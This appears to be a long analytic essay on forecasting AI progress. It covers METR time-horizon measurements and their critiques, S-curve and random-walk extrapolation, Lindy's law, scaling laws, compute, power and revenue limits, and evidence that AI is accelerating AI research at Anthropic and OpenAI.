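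The researcher still has to choose which success rate defines the horizon. METR usually uses 50%, but people also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses METR's data to find the longest tasks at which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. At those rates, the horizon grows about 80-fold in a year instead of 3.4-fold. The faster figure depends on how hard the people tried, since someone may give up on a long task out of boredom.

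An extra hour of length doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. METR's method assumes that every doubling of a task's length adds equally to its difficulty. In October 2026, Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted a curve that could rise steeply over some lengths and gently over others, then checked how well it predicted results on tasks they had left out. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures.

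The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which is why the tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold rise. At any task length, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon.

This problem affects METR's published chart less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. Equal distances on that chart may therefore represent roughly equal gains in ability, at least on the scale of their statistical model, even where the labels in minutes are wrong. This weakens the argument that METR's recent doublings represent more progress than its early ones. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate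 the horizons, so the method doesn't force the horizons to form a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

But they warn against assuming the relationship will hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the set they studied. Beyond that length, horizons could rise quickly with little gain in ability if difficulty has another flat stretch, or stall while models keep improving if it has a steep one. The relationship is also much weaker for some other kinds of work. METR found that the time people need is a poor guide to whether AI will answer questions about videos correctly.

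ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check examined a different part of the method, the human times. METR treats each time as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in the check.

The two analyses are compatible, because ErnestScribbler tested how often the horizon doubles, and Nguyen and Fithian examined what a doubling means. A 47% error in a horizon is a little over half a doubling, or about two months of progress at METR's latest rate. Such an error matters to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job this week, but it hardly affects a forecast for several years ahead.

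### Work that a program can't mark

Nearly all the tasks behind these estimates can be scored by a program, a limitation that no change of scale can correct. In METR's 228 tasks, a model has to produce something like a working function or a trained classifier, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that requiring automatic scoring favours tidy tasks over messy real work. It also favours the skills that companies can most easily improve through reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt.

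In its November 2026 update, METR tried to fill part of this gap with tasks that require judgement. Models did poorly at designing new tests of AI and worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He said that understanding this properly would take much more work. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

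Company data suggest a large gap between tests and ordinary work. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task can be for models to still complete it 80% of the time when employees assign it. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, which would be roughly nine and six hours.

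The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The longer figures are extrapolations, not METR's measurements of those models, and employees may set tasks that are impossible or badly explained. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 80% of the time. But employees do set such tasks, and a model that can't recognise them is less useful than its test scores suggest.

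In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) objects that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly. Todd's examples of rapid progress include a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Todd also argues that the standard techniques still work, though more slowly, when answers are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

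However, Naam calculates that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Both can be true, because a model can start to succeed at many hard tasks while it is still unreliable at easier ones. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they handed over.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Using an 80% horizon instead of a 50% one only partly solves the problem of reliability. METR fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The extra successes on hard tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the estimated success rate on easier tasks even if the model does them as well as before.

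Researchers can measure reliability more directly by asking each question several times, along with close variants, and counting it as passed only if the model is right every time.

Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly in every variant tested. The figures differ because the model gets some questions right on one try and wrong on another. It fails at least once on 14% of the questions, and if the variants are as hard as the originals, it fails about one in five tries at those questions (3 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.21). A user who tries one of them once will usually get a right answer and may wrongly conclude that the model can be trusted with it.

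The single-try score may be good enough for a person who checks every answer, but a company that lets a model act without supervision needs a score that measures consistent success. Very few capability curves plot that score.

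## Can the data alone show when a curve will level off?

Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not show how long the curve will keep rising. People often respond to exponential forecasts by pointing out that nothing can double forever, so every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. That is true, but it is only useful with an estimate of when the growth will slow. The obvious way to get one is curve fitting, which means finding the S-curve that best matches past data and seeing where it bends.

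### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve. Its height y grows at the rate

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards 0 and growth stops. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point.

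If y starts at 1 and doubles every period at first, its value after t periods is

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After three periods, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the result by only 6%. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to more than twice it. With measurements that rough, a measurement of a single model couldn't distinguish the two curves until about period 7, when the lower curve has already passed its inflection point.

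The mathematician John D. Cook tested this with made-up data in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. He took 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors, and had a standard program estimate the ceiling. The program found no answer when the points stopped well before the inflection point, and it failed again when they ran right up to it. Once the points reached 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and at 95% they narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18. The method worked only after the curve had visibly bent. The random errors Cook added were large compared with the early values, which made the test harder. But a reader who repeated it with 10,000 early points could estimate the growth rate but still not the ceiling.

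Real processes may not be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes growth that stays exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Two such curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are identical until they reach 50, so no number of perfect measurements below 50 could distinguish them. In one of the paper's simulations, two epidemics with very different patterns of immunity produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

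Sandberg and colleagues also describe a bias in S-curves fitted to early data, which tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current value. A forecaster who refits the curve every year may therefore keep predicting an imminent slowdown. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and the world's between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and took almost fifty years to pass that level, but world production kept growing, past many later predicted peaks. A July 2020 paper predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide in total, but by the following year there had been at least ten times as many cases.

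A wrong estimate of the ceiling affects a forecast's dates less than its predicted levels. In the formula above, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doubling periods. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about a year.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress might already be slowing. They fitted curves to data on the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their best S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

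METR had fitted an S-curve too, using models released up to March 2025, and had put the inflection point far in the future. So adding a few models was enough to move it into the past. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can "yield wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

The S-curve matched the 15 models much better than METR's exponential did. Ge and colleagues report squared errors, which convert to these typical errors in minutes:

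| Curve | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 |
| Two S-curves combined | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 18 |
| Two exponentials combined | 54 |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their S-curve with METR's exponential isn't fair. A single S-curve has three adjustable numbers, while an exponential has two. They also fitted their S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. With errors measured in minutes, the newest models almost entirely determine the fit because their horizons are the longest. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the total of squared errors, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4.

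The estimates METR had published by then gave some evidence of a slowdown. The horizon grew by about 23 minutes a month from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to o3, by 12 from o3 to GPT-5, and by 10 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the uncertainty range for the last model ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so wide that growth could have sped up instead.

Ge and colleagues' main proposal was a model with two parts:

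horizon = base ability × (1 + boost from reasoning)

In this model, the horizon is base ability multiplied by one plus a reasoning boost, which is zero for models without reasoning. Base ability and the boost each follow their own S-curve, so the horizon can keep rising after one of them has levelled off. For example, if base ability stays at 15 minutes while the boost grows from 1 to 7, the horizon rises from 30 minutes to two hours. The fitted curves had inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then flattened.

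Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one. But the number of S-curves is an input to the theorem. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning would add one more, and the past data don't show whether one will come. The researchers accept this. They call continued exponential growth plausible, say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, and note that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

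### How the forecast turned out

The single S-curve had its inflection point in June 2025, which implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, a little over three hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and METR's time-horizon estimates for the models released just before and after that month were 94 and 109 minutes.

METR had already published a higher figure, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025. That was seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's list of models ended just before Opus 4.5. That estimate alone wasn't decisive, because its range went down to 110 minutes. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, was well above the curve's ceiling.

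The two-part model's plateau hadn't appeared by November either. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the exponential trend had continued.

METR's original exponential came closer than the S-curve, but it was also too low. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. If that had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about nine and a half hours a year later, roughly a quarter of a working week. METR's change of tasks may explain part of the gap.

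### Other trends that forecasters expected to flatten

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranked the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" in his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Second were the solar power projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency. Edition after edition showed yearly installations levelling off or falling slightly, but actual installations kept growing at about the same rate. The agency describes its figures as scenarios that assume certain policies, not as forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

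The United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in birth rates would slow in countries where they were falling, but it continued at the same pace. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the decline has to end at some point. Alexander thinks it may have ended in South Korea in 2025, while rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

Alexander picked these examples because they show forecasters expecting a trend to bend without knowing what would bend it. Someone collecting examples of people who extrapolated too far could just as well pick the airspeed record.

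Counting failed forecasts also favours people who extrapolate. Suppose a trend lasts 20 years. Someone who predicts every year that it will end within a year is wrong 19 times, while someone who always predicts that it will continue is wrong once. But a company that builds factories for another decade of growth may lose far more when the trend ends in year 20 than a cautious company lost in any earlier year. Comparing the size of the errors is therefore more informative than counting them.

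### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. For someone who doesn't know the cause, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a process will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. For example, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and reads that one last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect it to erupt within the hour. Alexander dates AI's current period of growth from 2019, seven years before he wrote, and puts the chance of it ending within another two years at 22%.

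The calculation assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's life. The share of that life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend ends within two years, its whole life will be less than nine years, and more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance of that is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

In general, the chance that the trend lasts at least another x years is

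7 ÷ (7 + x)

The estimated chance that the trend continues for at least another seven years is 50%, so the median is seven more years. The chance falls to 26% for 20 years, 10% for 63 years and 1% for 693 years. There is no finite average, because the chance of extremely long durations shrinks too slowly.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which matches a different formula, where the chance of lasting another x years is the square of the expression above. The average is then exactly seven years, but the median is only 2.9 years, and the trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years. Nothing about AI makes one formula more plausible than the other. Alexander himself says he doesn't know what his assumed distribution would mean for AI.

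The reasoning goes back to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that there was a 50% chance his visit came during the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case it would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, or between one-third and three times its current age. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he published the argument in *Nature* with a 95% range for the remaining duration, from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times the past duration. For a seven-year-old trend, that means another two months to 273 years.

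Sandberg and colleagues think the argument can apply, with caution, to the date of an inflection point. They don't think it works for the height of a curve, because an S-curve is near its floor or ceiling most of the time. They also cite criticisms of Gott's rule by the physicist Carlton Caves.

One difficulty is choosing when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 (years) | Chance of ending within two years |
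|---|---|---|
| Neural networks' breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

Each row describes a different trend. The first is about neural networks improving quickly, and the last is about the faster pace since reasoning models arrived. Alexander writes that a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. The pace on several measures changed in 2024, so his wording supports the 54%. But that is the chance of any change, which could be another speed-up like the one in 2024.

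The 22% also depends on the assumption that people look at trends at random moments, which is probably false. Few people chart a trend that ended after a month, and more people ask about a trend as it becomes famous. If the number of people asking doubles every year until the trend ends, three-quarters of everyone who ever asks will do so in its last two years. That doesn't mean AI progress is about to stop, because interest would grow just as quickly in a trend with decades left.

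The rule also fails when people know something about limits. Nobody who learns that a dog is 14 years old would give it even odds of reaching 28. Knowledge of the physical and economic limits on AI growth matters in the same way. The measure may also become unusable. Seven more years of doubling every 3.6 months would take the horizon from one working week to about 200,000 years of full-time work, and it is hard to imagine a test with tasks that long.

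Alexander's strongest point holds despite these objections. Someone who claims that progress is about to stop needs a reason beyond the fact that all exponentials end, and someone who is sure it will last another 20 years needs a reason too.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond developed a method that doesn't require anyone to guess a ceiling or a date. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

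yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + random shock

The drift μ is the average change per year, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. If you fit a straight line, you assume that the series returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks add up.

To forecast τ years ahead, the method takes the average of the last m yearly changes and multiplies it by τ. The variance of the error is roughly

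K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Forecast error comes partly from shocks in the years ahead and partly from the estimate of the drift, the average yearly change. That estimate is always slightly wrong, and the mistake adds to the error every year. When a forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, the two sources contribute equally.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when a module cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. The logarithm of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, and K was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the expected fall is 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which gives a median price of about 15 cents. The standard deviation of the error is

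0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76

For the price to be higher in 2030 than in 2013, the forecast would have to be wrong by 1.7 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1%. Farmer and Lafond put the chance at 5% because they found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, which raises the standard deviation to about 1.03.

Like Nagy and colleagues, they tested the method on past data. For 53 technologies, they used six years of data at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts, many of which overlapped. Once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors grew with time almost exactly as the formula predicts. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 years, the most they could test well. Some technologies did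 change course abruptly, but too rarely to make forecasting useless.

Progress was slightly slower than the longer-range forecasts predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could have been chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence of a real bias, but it came from far fewer technologies. If technologies usually levelled off soon after a few good years, the bias would have been large and would have appeared early. Production figures probably wouldn't have improved the forecasts much, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that forecasts from Wright's law, which uses cumulative output, usually miss in the same direction as these and by a similar amount.

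Applying the method to AI takes some guesswork. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also vary more, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. METR's horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, a rate of 1.29 a year in natural logarithms, so K would be about 1.0. With seven years of data, a forecast for two years ahead is a 13-fold rise, with a standard deviation of

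1.0 × √(2 + 2²/7) ≈ 1.6

The horizon then has about a two-in-three chance of growing between 2.7-fold and 66-fold. There is about a 21% chance that it grows at less than half its usual rate over those two years. This happens to be close to Alexander's 22%, but a stricter or looser definition of a slowdown would give a different number. The formula for K is also being applied beyond the data behind it, because the fastest technology in that data, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year, and the data cover costs rather than time horizons.

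The good results on past technologies also apply only to those that were clearly improving, because Farmer and Lafond left out the rest. METR's series would pass that filter today, but nail prices would also have passed it in 1930, before they stopped falling.

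## What keeps AI capability growing, and what could slow it?

You can make a random-walk forecast without knowing why a trend exists, but the trend can still end when one of its causes runs out. Moore's chip designers, for example, ran out of wasted space to eliminate. AI progress depends on computing power, data, training methods and, lately, AI systems that help with the research. These grow at different rates and have different limits.

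### Scaling laws

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, found that a model's pretraining loss falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of data holds training back, the law is roughly

loss = a × C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute and a is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%.

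| Compute | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| about 1 million | 50% |

If a company adds the same amount of compute each year, the gains soon become very small. Going from 10 units to 11 cuts the loss by only 0.5%. For the loss to keep falling by the same percentage every year, compute has to grow by the same factor every year, or better methods have to make up the shortfall. Later research added a minimum loss to the formula, because part of any text is unpredictable.

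A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the compute. Researchers multiply the gains from compute and methods and call the result effective compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and the loss falls by 12%. If compute stops growing but methods still improve threefold, the loss falls by 5%.

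### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. Anthropic's runs seem to have grown much more slowly. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations per training run, and often far less.

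McCandlish's figure is less than five times GPT-4's compute after four years, whereas growth of 4.5 times a year would have produced a 400-fold increase. Most of Anthropic's lead over GPT-4 must therefore come from something other than bigger training runs. The small increase also suggests that Anthropic could still gain a lot from larger runs. McCandlish's figure leaves out the experiments that come before a run, so the company's total use of compute has probably grown much faster.

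Chips deliver roughly 40% more operations each year for the same money and the same power. If the compute in a training run grows 4.5-fold a year, its cost and its power supply therefore have to grow by

4.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.2

times a year, or about 105-fold in four years. A run that costs $1 billion would become one that costs $105 billion, which is imaginable for companies of today's size. But AI companies planned their first one-gigawatt sites for 2026, and 105 gigawatts is about a fifth of all the electricity the United States uses. Companies can spread a run over several sites or let it last longer, but they can't build power stations at that rate.

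In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would be feasible by 2030. It identified power as the tightest limit, followed by chip production. If training compute grew 4.5 times a year from 2022, it would reach that level in about six years.

Investors will pay for this only if revenue keeps up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. For example, if one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while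 another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue. It can't do so for very long, because two years of tenfold growth from $100 billion a year would take it to $10 trillion, about a twelfth of the world economy.

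### Better methods and more data

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, nearly a threefold improvement each year. The estimate is rough, with a range of five to 14 months.

Some of these gains are cheap. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. They cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the time again would take about 70 of these improvements and cost $175,000. The real cost would be higher, because people find the easy improvements first. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it on a large model takes a lot of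 compute.

The supply of training text is growing too slowly to keep up with compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a company with more compute should increase the size of its model and the amount of training text by about the same factor. With 100 times the compute, both should grow about tenfold. Epoch AI has estimated the supply of usable public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. A company that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens can therefore use ten times as much text and 100 times as much compute before it runs out of new text. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, that takes about three years.

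Developers can stretch the supply of training data by training on the same text several times, adding images and video, buying private data, or having models write new text. A shortage of text would probably slow pretraining gradually, since each substitute costs more or improves the model less than fresh human writing. Reinforcement learning faces a separate shortage, because programs can score few tasks outside programming and mathematics.

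### Gains that happen only once

AI progress can be fast for a while because one driver, such as reinforcement learning, is catching up with the others. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. It can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold by adding 9 units, and tenfold again by adding another 90. The next tenfold increase would take 900 more, so from then on reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute.

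A temporary speedup puts AI capability ahead of its earlier trend, and it stays ahead after growth returns to its usual rate. If time horizons normally double every seven months but double every three and a half months for one year, that year contains two years' worth of progress. The curve then stays 12 months ahead of the old one.

This could explain much of the speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI dates it to April on the ECI, where growth became 90% faster, and to October on METR's time horizons, where it became 40% faster. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. By November 2026 METR still found roughly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't come, though the forecast also covers 2027.

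One explanation is that other drivers took over in time. On gw's reading, for example, OpenAI cleared a two-year backlog in pretraining in 2026, which would be another one-off gain. A series of one-off gains can look like a steady trend for years, as gains from successive engine types did in the airspeed record. dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's Shortform* that reinforcement learning now uses so much of training compute that companies may not be able to double its share again.

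Reinforcement learning also takes more computing power as tasks get longer. An attempt at an eight-hour task uses far more than an attempt at a five-minute one, but in the simplest form of training each attempt produces a single score.

### What it costs to run the models

A reasoning model usually does better if it thinks for longer, but each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that part of the rise in time horizons comes from companies spending more on this computing power. He says the hourly cost of some models has come close to what a person would charge. If so, it may not be worth paying AI to do the longest tasks it can complete.

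Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reached the opposite conclusion. It agrees that the cost per task has risen sharply, but attributes this to models completing longer tasks, for which people would also charge more. Suppose a person charges $60 an hour and a model does a two-hour job for $6, which is 5% of the human price of $120. If a newer model does a 20-hour job for $60, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human price, which is now $1,200. Ord's worry would be justified if the newer model's work on that job cost $600.

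Both can be right about different tasks. A model costs most at the edge of its ability, where it reasons at length and often fails. If it succeeds half the time, each success takes two attempts on average, and someone has to spend time checking which one worked. On tasks well within its ability, it is usually far cheaper than a person. The price of a fixed level of ability has also fallen very fast, by 750-fold for GPQA questions in Mollick's comparison, so a task that is too expensive this year may be cheap next year. Running costs therefore seem more likely to delay the use of new abilities by a year or so than to stop the abilities from growing.

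Costs matter more inside AI companies, where researchers run many agents at once. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day. dprkay estimates from an earlier OpenAI graph that usage at the ninetieth percentile doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 a day by mid-August. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, five more doublings would bring it to $24,000 a day for each researcher at that level, so spending can't double every five weeks for much longer.

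### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI speeds up AI research, AI progress may accelerate. METR had unusually good access to study this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

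METR compared growth in Anthropic's version of the ECI before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

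METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower for all developers. The scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that's right, Anthropic would be improving at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because it depends on evidence that Anthropic removed from the report to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

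Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence. In a simplified version of the argument, half of normal progress comes from growing compute and half from better methods. Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments, and their rate of improvement grows with the square root of each. If AI makes researchers u times as productive and compute grows as before, then

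pace of progress = (1 + √u) ÷ 2

| Researchers' productivity, u | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 |

Doubling the overall pace therefore takes a ninefold gain in productivity. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Older evidence points to a smaller gain. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates from the same growth in code that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, but notes that others at METR disagree. In the table, a twofold productivity gain speeds up progress by only about 20%, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood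 Research had expected for the year. Researchers' productivity would have had to rise a great deal between spring and autumn to account for METR's result.

The square root is also an assumption. If 20% of a project's duration is waiting for training runs, researchers who worked infinitely fast would finish it only five times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far, but adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't examine it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Cotra writes that, if each speed-up helps to produce the next, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation doesn't account for possible bottlenecks.

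### The rival explanation

According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic got the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. If this is right, AI's help may not be needed to explain Anthropic's very similar speed-up either.

METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about why the fast pace has lasted. METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning still could be.

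Another possibility is that Mythos, a larger type of Claude model, caused a single jump and progress otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz grants that someone could argue this from public models alone, but Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to defend. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a new slope, the slope after Mythos was still 1.6 times the old one.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should keep rising at its present rate, or slow down as the gains from reinforcement learning shrink. If AI research assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, Anthropic's index should rise even faster in 2027, and OpenAI's should also speed up a second time, because its researchers use agents heavily too. The public ECI had shown no second speed-up at OpenAI by early December 2026, which slightly favours nostalgebraist's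 explanation. The evidence that persuaded METR may well be stronger, but readers cannot check it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. If all the leading companies published that last figure, outsiders could see whether a speed-up coincided with more reinforcement learning.

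### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

OpenAI has published more detail about its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how many research tasks agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

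In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

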